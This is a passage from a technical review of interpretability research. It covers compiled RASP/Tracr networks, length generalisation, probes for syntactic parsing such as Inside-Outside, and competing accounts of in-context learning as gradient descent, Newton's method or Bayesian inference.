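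They used 16 of the networks to compare five methods that search for circuits automatically. ACDC, which tests connections by intervening on them, clearly beat subnetwork probing, which learns what to keep by gradient descent. An earlier comparison, partly on circuits that people had found by hand, had not separated the two. But the networks in InterpBench have unusually small gradients, perhaps because of how long they were trained, and this may put some gradient-based methods at a disadvantage. Part of the ranking could therefore come from the benchmark itself. The networks are also tiny and run one algorithm each, so a tool that fails on them is unlikely to work on a large language model, but a tool that succeeds may still fail there. (Researchers have since built a benchmark for language-model agents on them too.)

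Benchmarks like this need many programs, and RASP is awkward to write. For *TracrBench*, Thurnherr and Scheurer (2024) asked GPT-4 to write programs for 121 simple tasks, such as replacing each element with 0 or 1 depending on whether its position is even or odd. GPT-4 got 49 right, and they wrote the other 72 by hand. In a later test with up to five attempts per task, GPT-4 Turbo solved 57 of 101 tasks (56 percent) in RASP, mostly easy ones, compared with 96 percent in Python. Thurnherr and Scheurer attributed the gap to how little RASP code there was to learn from and expected better models to close it. InterpBench includes 59 of their programs.

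### Reading compiled weights back into code

Tracr can produce any number of networks with known programs, so it can also supply training data for a decompiler, a network that translates weights into code. In *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers*, Thurnherr and Riesen (2024) generated and compiled about 533,000 random programs of 5 to 12 lines. Their decompiler resembles a speech recognition model, but its input is weight matrices and its output is RASP code.

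On 1,000 new programs, it reproduced the original code exactly in 26 percent of cases, and its program gave the same outputs as the original in 73 percent. The 73 percent figure overstates how often it found the original algorithm, since matching outputs can come from different algorithms. The 26 percent figure understates this because some mismatches in the code are trivial, such as taking the absolute value of a number that is never negative. Two different programs may even compile to the same weights.

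Thurnherr and Riesen don't claim that the method works on trained networks, whose weights are dense and far less orderly. Their decompiler also has about a thousand times as many parameters as the networks it decompiles. Even when it succeeds, a person may need several minutes to work out what the code does, partly because random programs rarely do anything sensible. According to *Exploring Automated Weight Space Interpretability*, Langosco and colleagues had trained a similar decompiler for compiled networks in 2023.

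### Short programs and longer inputs

RASP also gives researchers a way to predict what training will produce. The evidence concerns length generalisation, which means correct behaviour on inputs longer than any in training. A network that has memorised its examples, or learned a shortcut that works only for short inputs, should fail this test. Zhou, Bradley and colleagues (2023), in *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?*, proposed that a transformer is likely to pass it under three conditions:

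1. One transformer, with one set of weights, can represent the correct solution for inputs of every length.
2. The solution is simple to write in RASP-L, a restricted version of RASP.
3. The training data are varied enough that no shorter program fits them and then fails on longer inputs.

RASP-L leaves out operations that a transformer could represent but would struggle to learn. Numbers must be small integers, and each position can use information only from itself and earlier positions. A program may compare indices or shift them by one, but it may not do other arithmetic with them. The reversal program above breaks the last rule because it subtracts each index from the length.

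Zhou and colleagues tested the idea on seven tasks:

| Task | Short RASP-L program known | Performance on longer inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Count from one number to another | Yes | Near perfect at twice the training length |
| Find the most frequent symbol | Yes | Perfect with at least 10 extra tokens |
| Copy a sequence without repeats | Yes | Perfect at length 50 after training up to 40 |
| Sort numbers | Yes | Strong at length 50 after training up to 35 |
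| Copy a sequence of two repeating symbols | No | Fails |
| Add decimal numbers | No | No better than chance with 5 extra tokens |
| Tell whether the number of 1s is odd or even (parity) | No | No better than chance with 5 extra tokens |

The program matters because the same method doesn't work for both kinds of copying. If no token repeats within the string being copied, the network can find the previous occurrence of the current token and output whatever followed it, as an induction head does. With only two symbols, the current token occurs in many places, so the network has to track its position by arithmetic on indices.

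Zhou and colleagues also used the idea to change the results, which is stronger evidence than sorting tasks into two groups when the results are already known. For addition, they put matching labels in front of corresponding digits, which removed the need for index arithmetic, and wrote the answer from right to left, so that each carry depended only on what came before. Most networks trained on numbers of more than 40 digits then added 50-digit numbers perfectly, even with the longest possible chain of carries. For parity, they had the network write down a running answer after each 1. All networks trained on up to 40 digits were then perfect at 50 digits. But writing out intermediate steps made finding the most frequent symbol harder, as they had predicted, because the steps for that task had no short program.

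In another experiment, a network learned to compute whether all 20 bits of its input were 1. The last five bits were always 1 during training, so the network could have ignored them. But it gave the right answer every time a 0 appeared among those five. A rival theory, in which transformers learn the lowest-degree polynomial that fits the data, predicts that the network ignores those bits. The shortest RASP-L program checks for a 0 at any position, and excluding five positions would make it longer.

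*How Far Can Transformers Reason?* (2024) is more sceptical, arguing that a short program doesn't make a task easy to learn, since a large transformer with random initial weights mixes many computations chaotically. Zavoral, Variš and Bojar (2024) report experiments in *Adversarial Testing as a Tool for Interpretability* that might seem to support this. They trained small transformers to copy sequences of a's and b's, to swap the two letters, or to reverse the order. All three tasks have very short RASP programs, but the networks failed as soon as inputs exceeded the training length. When copying or swapping, they usually wrote a correct beginning and stopped too early.

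These failures count against the idea that any short RASP program is enough, but less against the narrower claim about RASP-L. In RASP, copying leaves each token where it is, whereas these networks had to write the copy one token at a time. Zhou and colleagues found that this two-symbol copying fails. Reversal needs index arithmetic, and Zavoral and colleagues gave the network only one layer for it, although the program needs two.

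Another response is to change the architecture. *Looped Transformers for Length Generalization* (2024) considers tasks that a transformer could solve by repeating a RASP-L program, including parity, addition and copying with repeats. It trains transformers that run the same layers as many times as the input requires, and they generalise to longer inputs better than the baselines.

### Making the conjecture precise

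Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that their conjecture is not fully formal. They could write programs for some tasks and not for others, but failing to find a short program does not prove that none exists. Even addition in the usual order has a RASP-L program once the digits have labels, though it is long. Finding the shortest program that fits a given training set is probably intractable.

Yang and Chiang (2024), in *Counting Like Transformers*, defined a more limited language, C-RASP, whose programs can do little more than count. At each position, a program can count how many positions so far meet a condition, add, subtract and compare such counts, and combine true-or-false values. The following program checks whether brackets match:

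```
opens(i)      = number of "(" up to position i
closes(i)     = number of ")" up to position i
violation(i)  = closes(i) > opens(i)
violations(i) = number of positions up to i with a violation
accept(i)     = violations(i) = 0 and opens(i) = closes(i)
```

On the input "())(", the running counts of opening brackets are 1, 1, 1, 2 and those of closing brackets are 0, 1, 2, 2. The totals are equal at the end, but after the third position there have been more closing than opening brackets, so the program rejects the input.

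C-RASP's restrictions allow its programs to be translated exactly into standard transformers, with ordinary attention and layer normalisation, for inputs of any length. In contrast, RASP assumes idealised attention, and Tracr needs approximations and a maximum length. An attention head in the translated network produces each count divided by i + 1, because it averages over the start token and the i positions so far. Two counts at the same position have the same divisor, so the network can compare them correctly without undoing the division. Yang and Chiang also proved that C-RASP programs recognise exactly the same sets of strings as the formulas of a particular counting logic. Researchers can therefore try to prove whether a task has a C-RASP program, instead of relying on whether someone has managed to write one.

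Later theoretical work links C-RASP to length generalisation, as Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) describe in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*. This theory is most developed for networks like GPT-2, which mark each position with its own vector.

### From behaviour to a first candidate

The conjecture lets a researcher choose a candidate algorithm from a network's behaviour before examining its internals. If a network trained on short sequences also copies longer ones correctly, it has probably not memorised its examples, and the induction-head program is an obvious candidate to test first. If the network fails on longer sequences, the researcher has less reason to expect any compact program.

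The choice of program still has to take the training data into account. Weiss and colleagues trained their sorting networks on only a small alphabet, and the networks learned a method suited to small alphabets. Zhou and colleagues found some evidence that their counting networks run the program they had written for the task, but they do not claim that a trained network's weights will generally resemble the compiled version. Finding out whether they do requires looking inside trained networks. Huang and colleagues have since extracted short RASP-like programs from some of these.

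## Parsing algorithms from linguistics as candidates

Researchers interpreting a language model can take candidate algorithms from existing work on parsing. Since the 1960s, linguists and computer scientists have developed parsers, which use a grammar to work out a sentence's structure as a tree. If a language model keeps track of grammar, one of these algorithms might describe how it does so.

This idea became more plausible in 2019, when John Hewitt and Christopher Manning read approximate trees from the activations of BERT, which learns by predicting masked words and never sees a tree in training. They used dependency trees, which link each word to the word it depends on, such as an adjective to its noun. As *Finding Universal Grammatical Relations in Multilingual BERT* (2020) explains, their "structural probe" searches for a matrix B such that

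‖Bh_i − Bh_j‖² ≈ the number of links between words i and j in the tree,

where h_i and h_j are the activations for the two words. A standard algorithm then turns the predicted distances into a tree, as *A Non-Linear Structural Probe* (2021) describes. Other probes recovered trees of nested phrases. But a network that carries information about a tree has not necessarily parsed the sentence.

### Probing nonsense sentences

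Hall Maudslay and Cotterell (2021), in *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?*, doubted that these probes measured syntax at all. In ordinary sentences, the meanings of the words reveal much of the structure. A probe could link "dog" to "barked" because dogs bark, without any information about grammar. To test this, they replaced many words in an English test set with invented ones that had suitable grammatical endings. The trees stayed the same, so a probe that read only syntax should have done equally well on both versions.

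All the probes did worse. One type, scored by the percentage of correct links, lost an average of 15.4 points across BERT, GPT-2 and RoBERTa, a variant of BERT. It still beat the baselines. On BERT, it scored 20.4 points higher than a baseline that used only the individual words and their positions. With the structural probe, BERT's lead over a baseline that doesn't use the words fell by 53 percent, and GPT-2 did slightly worse than linking each word to the next.

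Hall Maudslay and Cotterell did not conclude that BERT lacks syntax. They had trained the probes on ordinary sentences, so the probes may have learned to rely on meaning even if the activations also contained syntax. A fairer test would train the probes on nonsense sentences too, but that would have required more invented words than the researchers had.

### The Inside-Outside algorithm

Zhao, Panigrahi and colleagues (2023), in *Do Transformers Parse while Predicting the Masked Word?*, addressed the problem by proposing a specific algorithm and training networks on text without semantic cues. A probabilistic context-free grammar generated the text. Such a grammar starts from one symbol and keeps replacing symbols, choosing each replacement according to fixed probabilities. In their version, a symbol for a phrase becomes two symbols, and a symbol for a part of speech becomes a word. The following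 toy grammar has S for sentence, NP for noun phrase, VP for verb phrase, N for noun and V for verb:

```
S  -> NP V   0.5       N -> company 0.5, plans 0.3, change 0.2
S  -> N VP   0.5       V -> plans 0.5, change 0.5
NP -> N N    1.0
VP -> V N    1.0
```

It can generate "company plans change" in two ways. Either a company's plans change, or a company plans a change.

The Inside-Outside algorithm weighs such readings without listing every tree. It first computes inside probabilities. The inside probability α(A,i,j) is the probability that symbol A generates words i to j. For a single word, it is the probability of the rule that produces the word. For longer spans,

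α(A,i,j) = Σ P(A → B C) · α(B,i,k) · α(C,k+1,j),

where the sum covers all pairs of symbols B and C and all places k at which the span could be split. For the toy sentence:

1. "company plans" as an NP has probability 1 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15.
2. "plans change" has probability 1 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10 as a VP, and 1 × 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06 as an NP.
3. The whole sentence has probability 0.5 × 0.15 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.0625.

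The algorithm then works down from the top to compute the outside probability β(A,i,j), which is the probability of generating the rest of the sentence with an A in place of words i to j. For "company plans" as an NP, it is P(S → NP V) times the probability that V generates "change", or 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Multiplying the inside and outside probabilities gives the marginal span probability, μ(A,i,j) = α(A,i,j) · β(A,i,j).

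| Span and symbol | Inside | Outside | Marginal | Share of 0.0625 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "company plans" as NP | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.0375 | 60% |
| "plans change" as VP | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.025 | 40% |
| "plans change" as NP | 0.06 | 0 | 0 | 0% |

The last row shows why the algorithm needs the outside pass. "Plans change" could be a compound noun on its own, but no rule allows one after "company". A parser that picks the tree with the highest total marginal probability would choose the reading in which a company's plans change.

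### Fitting the algorithm into a transformer

Zhao and colleagues proved that a transformer can run the inside-outside algorithm exactly on sentences up to a fixed length. In their construction, each layer in the first half computes the inside probabilities for spans of one length, starting with the shortest. For each grammar symbol, one attention head gives every possible split of a span a score equal to that split's contribution to the inside probability, then adds up the scores. The second half of the network computes the outside probabilities in the same way, from long spans to short ones.

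The construction is far too large to describe BERT. Its English grammar has about 1,600 symbols, so parsing a typical 25-word sentence takes about 1,600 heads per layer, 50 layers and a residual stream with 80,000 dimensions. BERT has 12 heads per layer, 12 layers and 768 dimensions.

An approximate version comes closer. It keeps only the 20 most frequent phrase symbols and 45 parts of speech, then compresses the values for the phrase symbols into 15 combinations, which cuts the number of heads to 15. The parser's F1 score, averaged over sentences, falls from 78.8 to 71.3 percent. (F1 combines the share of predicted phrases that are correct with the share of correct phrases that the parser finds.) A baseline that always branches to the right scores below 40 percent. The approximate version still needs two layers per word and, for 25 words, 1,275 dimensions.

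Parsing may not require so much depth. *Context-Free Recognition with Transformers* (2026) gives an exact construction for transformers that reuse their layers in a loop, and the number of steps grows only logarithmically with sentence length.

### Why training might favour it

Computing these quantities can help a network predict masked words. If the third word of the toy sentence is masked, the outside probability there is 0.5 × 0.15 = 0.075 for a verb and 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.125 for a noun, so the masked word has a 37.5 percent chance of being a verb and a 62.5 percent chance of being a noun. The probability that it is "change" is then 0.375 × 0.5 + 0.625 × 0.2, or about 31 percent.

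This is the exact probability under the grammar, so no other prediction can do better on average. Zhao and colleagues extended the proof to several masked words by treating the mask as an extra word that the grammar sometimes generates. They preferred Inside-Outside to the older CYK algorithm because CYK has no explicit connection to this training task. *Neuro-symbolic Syntactic Parsing* (2026) describes CYK, which fills in a table of the symbols that could generate each span.

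The proof of optimality covers only the predictions, however. Any other procedure that arrives at the same probabilities would be equally good.

### What the probes found

To see what training produces, Zhao and colleagues trained several versions of RoBERTa on ten million sentences generated by the English grammar, then trained probes to recover the trees. On generated sentences, a small neural probe reached an F1 score of 73.7 percent for a 12-layer network, compared with 81.6 percent for the Inside-Outside algorithm. The same probe reached only 39.1 percent from the word embeddings that enter the first layer. A probe still scored 67.0 percent on real English, although neither it nor the network had been trained on real text.

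However, a probe can get much of this score from neighbouring words. A probe given the embeddings of three adjacent words, before the network had processed them, reached 62.7 percent. Such a method can score well on F1 because trees contain many short phrases.

The researchers tested the link to the algorithm more directly with a second set of probes, which predicted marginal span probabilities from the activations at the two ends of a span. As a control, they trained the same probes to predict random numbers assigned to pairs of words. If a probe does equally well on the control, its score may reflect the probe's ability to learn arbitrary targets. The table gives the correlations for the 12-layer network on real English.

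| Words in span | Linear probe | Linear probe, control | Neural probe | Neural probe, control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.62 | 0.93 | 0.66 |
| 5 | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.79 | 0.66 |
| 10 | 0.51 | 0.58 | 0.77 | 0.68 |

For short spans, the activations clearly contain something close to the marginal probabilities. For spans of ten words the evidence is weak, since the linear probe did better on random numbers than on the marginal probabilities, and the neural probe did only 0.09 better on the probabilities. Yet a full parser and a network that looks only at nearby words should differ most on long spans.

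### Can run, has reason to run, runs

The study's construction proves that a transformer can run the Inside-Outside algorithm on sentences of limited length, but it does not prove that a network of BERT's size can do so.

The claim that training favors the algorithm rests on the proof that it is optimal. In practice, its advantage may be small. A one-layer network had a perplexity of 110.6 on the masked-word task, compared with 106.7 for 12 layers. (Perplexity measures how uncertain the predictions are, and lower is better.) A network can therefore predict masked words nearly as well with much less computation than a full parse requires.

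The probes do not show how a trained network reaches its outputs, so they are not enough to establish that it runs the algorithm. Geiger and colleagues showed with their tiny addition network that a probe can read a quantity that has no effect on the output. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their networks may use a very different mechanism that happens to carry the same information.

Some of the results are evidence against the network following the construction literally. Information about the trees levels off after three or four layers, and a network with only three layers scored 72.6 percent on the tree probe, almost as high as the 12-layer network. Later layers tend to attend to more distant words, which loosely fits an algorithm that builds up from short spans. But the heads within one layer attend over many distances, whereas the construction handles one span length per layer.

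### Dynamic programming in GPT-2

In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) looked for a similar algorithm in networks that predict the next token. Their candidate was dynamic programming, which solves a large problem by combining stored answers to smaller ones, as the inside recursion does. In their yes-or-no version of that recursion, DP(i,j,a) records whether symbol a can generate tokens i+1 through j.

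English was too easy for their purpose, so they designed grammars whose strings run to hundreds of tokens and are ambiguous at every local stretch. Networks of GPT-2's size learned them well. Dynamic programming needs stored answers and a way to combine them, and Allen-Zhu and Li found signs of both:

- **Storage.** On the hardest grammar, linear probes on GPT-2 identified the symbols above each token with 86 to 100 percent accuracy, depending on the level of the tree. The range was 45 to 71 percent for a network with random weights. At the end of a phrase, the activations there and at the adjacent tokens were enough to identify the phrase's symbol.
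- **Combination.** Joining two neighbouring phrases requires the end of the second to read what the network stored at the end of the first. After subtracting the average attention for each distance, the researchers found that tokens at the ends of phrases favour the nearest earlier phrase ends.

The same study also tested a variant of the network with fixed attention, in which each head averages over a set number of preceding tokens whatever the input. This variant cannot attend selectively to the ends of phrases, yet probes on it were 93 to 100 percent accurate on the hardest grammar. Accurate probes are therefore no evidence for the attention pattern that the dynamic programming account relies on. The pattern may still help, since networks with a modern form of flexible attention matched the grammar's probabilities more closely than the fixed variant did.

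Allen-Zhu and Li claim only that the networks largely mimic dynamic programming. They point out that one can order and prune its steps in exponentially many ways, so it is nearly impossible to identify a specific version. Their candidate is therefore a family of algorithms, which is harder to refute than a single algorithm.

They also found that a BERT-style network stored less about the largest phrases. They suggest that the network can usually fill in a masked token by matching patterns in the surrounding 20 or so tokens. If so, this shortcut does nearly as well on the training objective as Inside-Outside, which is optimal for it.

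### The order in which structure appears

A candidate that predicts when and where each quantity appears is easier to test. In *Stagewise and Interpretable Emergence of Inside-Outside Computation in Transformer-based Language Models*, Parley (2026) trained GPT-2-style networks to predict the last token of sentences from a grammar with three levels. In one version, all training sentences had the same tree shape, while in the other, each symbol could split into two or three, so the network also had to infer the shape. *A theory of platonic representations in language models* (2026), summarising earlier work, notes that an upward pass is enough when the shape is fixed.

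With a fixed shape, each layer of a three-layer network added one level of the grammar to the prediction. When the shapes varied, the most abstract symbol that Parley probed for became readable around the middle of both 6-layer and 12-layer networks, and the prediction kept improving through the second half. An inside pass followed by an outside pass would produce this order. Three-layer networks never reached the best possible prediction when the shapes varied, despite long training.

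The prediction error also fell in steps during training. It paused at values that Parley could calculate from the grammar for a predictor that knows only the lowest level, then two levels, then all three. At each further drop, probes could newly read a symbol of the kind that the next level requires. A rival explanation would have to account for both the steps and the layers. But another algorithm that uses the same levels of grammar would reach the same error, and the evidence from inside the network again comes only from probes.

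BERT shows a similar order on natural language. *Derivational Probing* (2025) found that small units such as noun phrases emerge in its lower layers, while the links between the main verb and its dependents emerge in higher layers.

### Causal tests

The toy grammar shows what a causal test could look like. The Inside-Outside algorithm gives "change" a 31 percent probability of filling the blank in both "company plans ___" and "change plans ___". But the inside probability of the first two words as an NP is 0.15 for "company plans" and 0.06 for "change plans". If a researcher copies the 0.06 into the run on "company plans ___" and changes nothing else, the probability of "change" falls to 26 percent. Under an algorithm that looks only at the previous word, it would stay at 31 percent. The corresponding interchange intervention on a trained network could therefore distinguish between these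 two candidates, even though they give the same predictions for both sentences.

The causal experiments of 2025 and 2026 have mostly tested single grammatical relations rather than a whole parser. Several concern filler-gap constructions, such as "what did she buy", where "what" stands for the missing object of "buy". *Causal Interventions Reveal Shared Structure Across English Filler-Gap Constructions* (2025) reports that these constructions share structure inside language models. *Filling in the Mechanisms* (2026) notes that earlier interventions had stronger effects when the subjects of the two sentences were both animate or both inanimate. This suggests that the interventions moved some information about meaning along with the syntax.

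In *Do Syntax Heads Influence Model Behavior?*, Timkey and Linzen (2026) tested four attention heads in GPT-2 small that usually attend from a verb to its subject. They used 48 sentence openings such as "The flower by the bed is", where "blooming" fits if the subject is the flower and "made" fits if it is the bed. They forced all four heads to attend only to the wrong noun, in this case "bed". If these heads determined which noun GPT-2 treats as the subject, it should then have given "made" a higher probability than "blooming".

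Redirecting the four heads usually didn't make GPT-2 respond as if the wrong noun were the subject. On a scale where 1 means that GPT-2 responds as if the true subject were the only noun, and 0 means that it responds as if the wrong noun were the only one, its average score fell only from 0.94 to 0.72. This drop was not reliably larger than the drop from redirecting four randomly chosen heads. The four heads did have a larger effect than the random ones on a second measure, based on the probabilities of all possible next words. Timkey and Linzen call the evidence for a causal role "mixed to negative".

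The result is evidence that these four heads aren't the mechanism, at least for one type of English sentence in one small model. GPT-2 may still have an internal record of the subject, and that information may reach the prediction by other routes, much as backup heads took over when Wang and colleagues disabled the name movers.

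## Learning algorithms from statistics as candidates

Researchers have used existing algorithms from statistics as candidates to explain in-context learning. In-context learning is a language model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt, which GPT-3 first showed in 2020. The model's weights don't change during this process, so any learning has to happen in the activations. The network may be running a learning algorithm during its forward pass.

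Most of this research uses linear regression. The prompt contains pairs (x, y) and a final x, the query, and the network predicts the missing y. In *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?* (2022), each x is a list of 20 random numbers, and y is the sum of those numbers, each multiplied by its own hidden coefficient. Every prompt has a new list of coefficients, w, so the network can't memorise w and has to use the pairs.

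The candidates are easiest to compare when x is a single number. Suppose the prompt gives the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4) and the query 3.

- Least squares chooses the w with the smallest total squared error, which is Σxy / Σx² = 10/5.
- Ridge regression adds a penalty λw², which pulls w towards zero and gives 10/(5 + λ).
- Gradient descent starts at w = 0 and repeatedly moves w in the direction that reduces the error. The learning rate η sets the size of the steps.
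- Bayesian averaging weights each possible w by its probability given the pairs, then averages the predictions.

| Candidate | w | Prediction for 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent, one step with η = 0.1 | 1 | 3 |
| Gradient descent, two steps | 1.5 | 4.5 |
| Ridge regression with λ = 1 | 1.67 | 5 |
| Least squares | 2 | 6 |
| Bayesian averaging, if w can only be 1 or 2.5 | 2.3 | 6.9 |

The last row assumes that both values of w are equally likely beforehand and that y contains noise with variance 1. If w instead comes from a normal distribution around zero with variance τ², and the noise is normal with variance σ², Bayesian averaging gives the same answer as ridge regression with λ = σ²/τ². As σ² approaches zero, both approach least squares.

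### Gradient descent inside an attention layer

Gradient descent became a leading candidate because one attention layer can carry out a step of it. The error to reduce is ½Σ(w·x_i − y_i)², and its gradient is Σ(w·x_i − y_i)x_i. Starting from w = 0, one step therefore gives

w = η Σ y_i x_i,

and the prediction for the query is

w·x_query = η Σ y_i (x_i·x_query).

An attention head computes something very similar. It compares a query vector with each token's key vector, then adds up the tokens' value vectors, weighted by the results. Standard attention passes the comparisons through a softmax, a function that turns them into shares adding up to 1. Linear attention leaves out the softmax, so its output is Σ value_i (key_i·query). If the key is x_i, the value is ηy_i and the query is x_query, this sum is the gradient step. For the two pairs above, it gives 0.1 × (2×3 + 4×6) = 3.

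In *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022) showed how each further layer can take another step of gradient descent. Each layer in their construction subtracts the current prediction from every y in the prompt rather than storing w, so after the first step the values 2 and 4 become 1 and 2. The second layer applies the same formula to these new values and gets 0.1 × (1×3 + 2×6) = 1.5, which brings the total to 4.5.

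In contrast, the construction in *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?* (Akyürek et al., 2022) writes w into the activations and needs several layers to process one example. A researcher searching for a variable w would find it in this network but not in the other, although both run gradient descent.

Least squares requires a division, or a matrix inversion when x has several numbers, but attention only multiplies and adds. *In-context learning of solution to simple linear regression task* (2026) points out that gradient descent divides implicitly. In the example, its steps build up 1/5 as 0.1 × (1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + ...). A transformer can also divide through layer normalisation, which Akyürek and colleagues used to construct an exact update of a ridge solution.

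### Comparing trained networks with the textbook

To find out what training produces, von Oswald and colleagues trained a single layer of linear attention on prompts with ten pairs. Its predictions were almost identical to those of one gradient step with the best learning rate, and changed in the same way when the query changed. Since different algorithms could behave this similarly, they also compared the weights. After a simple rescaling, they could average the trained weights with the hand-constructed ones without increasing the error. On inputs larger than those used in training, the trained and hand-constructed layers got worse by the same amount.

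Few candidates in this field have such direct support, but there were also few other algorithms the network could have learned. *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner* (2023) proves that a single layer of linear attention cannot do better on this task than one step of gradient descent.

Deeper networks did better than plain gradient descent with one step per layer. Von Oswald and colleagues could match them with a variant, GD++, which also transforms the inputs at each step to correct for differences in how steeply the error rises in different directions. For a five-layer network, they had to fit ten numbers, a learning rate and a transformation strength for each layer. The predictions of GD++ then agreed almost perfectly with the network's, but averaging the two sets of weights increased the error. The evidence for GD++ in the five-layer network therefore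 comes mainly from its outputs.

Akyürek and colleagues trained standard transformers with softmax attention and MLP layers, and compared their predictions with those of several textbook methods. With 16 layers and eight coefficients to infer, the network agreed closely with least squares and much less with one gradient step, ridge regression or averaging the nearest examples. This held even when the prompt had fewer than eight pairs and many choices of w fitted perfectly. In that case, least squares conventionally takes the w with the smallest length, and the network's predictions closely matched the ones this w gives.

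When the researchers added noise, the best match became ridge regression, with λ at the value given by Bayesian statistics. The best match also depended on depth. Without noise, one-layer networks were closest to a single gradient step, though not very close, while networks with two to four layers were closest to ridge regression and those with at least eight were closest to least squares.

Akyürek and colleagues place these comparisons at Marr's computational level. To study the algorithmic level, they trained probes to read two quantities from the activations. The probes could recover Σ y_i x_i from around layer 7 and the least-squares w from around layer 12, an order that fits both gradient descent and ridge regression. But the probes had to be non-linear, while the constructions store these quantities linearly.

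### The case for Newton's method

Fu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression*, argue that gradient descent is too slow to explain deeper networks. Their alternative is a version of Newton's method that repeatedly improves an estimate M of the inverse of S, where S is Σx² in the example and a matrix in general. Each update is

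M_new = 2M − M S M,

and the coefficients are w = M Σ y_i x_i. The table shows the predictions for the earlier example, where S = 5, if M starts at 0.1.

| Updates | Gradient descent | Newton's method |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 3 |
| 1 | 3 | 4.5 |
| 2 | 4.5 | 5.625 |
| 3 | 5.25 | 5.977 |
| 8 | 5.977 | 6.000 |

With this starting point, k Newton updates give exactly the same prediction as 2^k gradient steps. We therefore can't tell the methods apart from a single prediction, but we can from how quickly their predictions change over successive steps.

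To measure the pace, Fu and colleagues trained a 12-layer transformer on problems with 20 coefficients. They then trained a separate readout for each layer to turn its activations into a prediction, and found how many Newton updates and how many gradient steps best matched that prediction. Between layers 3 and 9, each layer added about three Newton updates. The matching number of gradient steps grew exponentially, and some layers made as much progress as hundreds of gradient steps.

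Another experiment used inputs whose variance was 100 times as large in some directions as in others. Gradient descent took 2,000 steps to converge on these inputs, but the transformer still performed like Newton's method after 21 updates, the same number as for ordinary inputs.

This is strong evidence against plain gradient descent with one step per layer, but it does not show that the network uses Newton's method in particular, because BFGS, which estimates curvature from successive gradients, showed a similar steady relation to the layers. Fu and colleagues therefore claim only that the network approximates some second-order method (one that uses curvature).

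They also proved that a transformer can run k Newton updates in k + 8 layers. With 12 layers, this construction can run only four updates, but it takes 21 to match the trained network, so the network must work differently. The readouts are also probes, so they may extract predictions that the network does not form at that layer.

The two sides may also be closer than their names suggest, because GD++ corrects for curvature, and Fu and colleagues acknowledge later work by Vladymyrov and colleagues in which a variant of gradient descent imitates Newton's method. *In-context learning of closed form solution to simple linear regression task* (2026) adds a third position, reporting that a trained transformer with linear attention mainly computes the solution directly instead of taking gradient steps.

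### Why matching outputs settle so little

Training rewards accurate predictions, so any network that has learned the task well will predict much like the best possible predictor. Without noise and with enough pairs, that predictor is least squares. Gradient descent and Newton's method both converge to it, as does ridge regression as λ approaches zero. We would therefore expect a good network's predictions to closely match those of any of these methods, whatever the network does internally.

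The candidates differ most before they have converged, or where their assumptions matter, so the informative experiments use shallow networks, intermediate layers, noisy data, very short prompts or inputs unlike those in training. Experiments can also use deliberately misleading prompts. *Transformers Efficiently Perform In-Context Logistic Regression via Normalized Gradient Descent* (Zhang and Cao, 2026) cites a 2024 study by Anwar and colleagues, which found that prompts designed to fool a transformer often fail to fool classical algorithms. Such prompts also transfer poorly between transformers trained from different random starting points, so even networks trained on the same task may not share one algorithm.

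The term "gradient descent" also needs care, because the claim that a network runs it has content only if the loss, the quantity to be reduced, is fixed in advance, for instance as the squared error on the examples. *Learning without training* (Dherin, Munn and colleagues, 2025) shows that the effect of a prompt on a transformer block is mathematically equivalent to a small change in the weights of its MLP layer. As the prompt grows token by token, these changes form a sequence that can be written as gradient descent. But the paper points out that any sequence of additive changes can be written this way if one may choose the loss at each step. For example, a change in w from 1 to 1.7 is a gradient step with η = 0.1 on the loss −7w.

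### Do the results carry over to language models?

The networks discussed so far were trained only on regression prompts. In *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023) object that such networks provide little evidence about language models, which acquire in-context learning from ordinary text. Some weights implement gradient descent, and special training can find them, but it doesn't follow that a language model has such weights.

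Researchers tested LLaMA-7B on tasks such as sorting news articles by topic. In one condition, the prompt contained up to eight examples. In the other, they fine-tuned the model on the same examples by gradient descent and left them out of the prompt. The two versions differed more in how they ranked the most likely next words than the same model did when the examples in its prompt were reordered. Fine-tuning on eight news examples gave 42 percent accuracy, and reaching 69 percent took 512 examples.

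A second difference was that LLaMA's answers depended on the order of the examples, while gradient descent on a whole batch gives the same result in any order. Akyürek and colleagues' construction handles examples one at a time, so it could also be sensitive to order. Shen and colleagues therefore also tested versions of gradient descent that work this way, and LLaMA was still considerably more sensitive to order than those versions.

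A third argument is less convincing. Von Oswald and colleagues' construction would make more than 99.99 percent of the weights in LLaMA's query and key matrices zero, and the real matrices have far fewer weights near zero. But rotating the residual stream would remove most of the construction's zeros without changing its outputs.

The experiments count against the broad claim that learning from a prompt is equivalent to fine-tuning the model. They are weaker evidence against the narrower claim that the model runs gradient descent on a small model represented in its activations, because nobody knows where in LLaMA to look for one. Shen and colleagues also tried updating only the value matrix of a single layer, and this did not match learning from a prompt either, but they could not test every possibility. They do not propose an alternative algorithm.

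### Training decides which strategy appears

Later work has shifted from identifying which algorithm transformers use to identifying when they use each one. One factor is the number of different tasks in training. *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (2023) limits training to a fixed set of coefficient lists. With up to about 64 lists, the transformer performed like Bayesian averaging over exactly those lists and could not solve problems with new ones. It became able to solve them when trained on many more lists, with the change coming at around 2,900 in a small transformer.

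In the earlier example, if training included only w = 1 and w = 2.5, the best prediction for the query 3 is 6.9, as in the first table. If w was instead drawn from a normal distribution with variance 1, the best prediction is 5, the same as the answer from ridge regression. Both predictions are Bayesian, but they are based on different sets of possible tasks.

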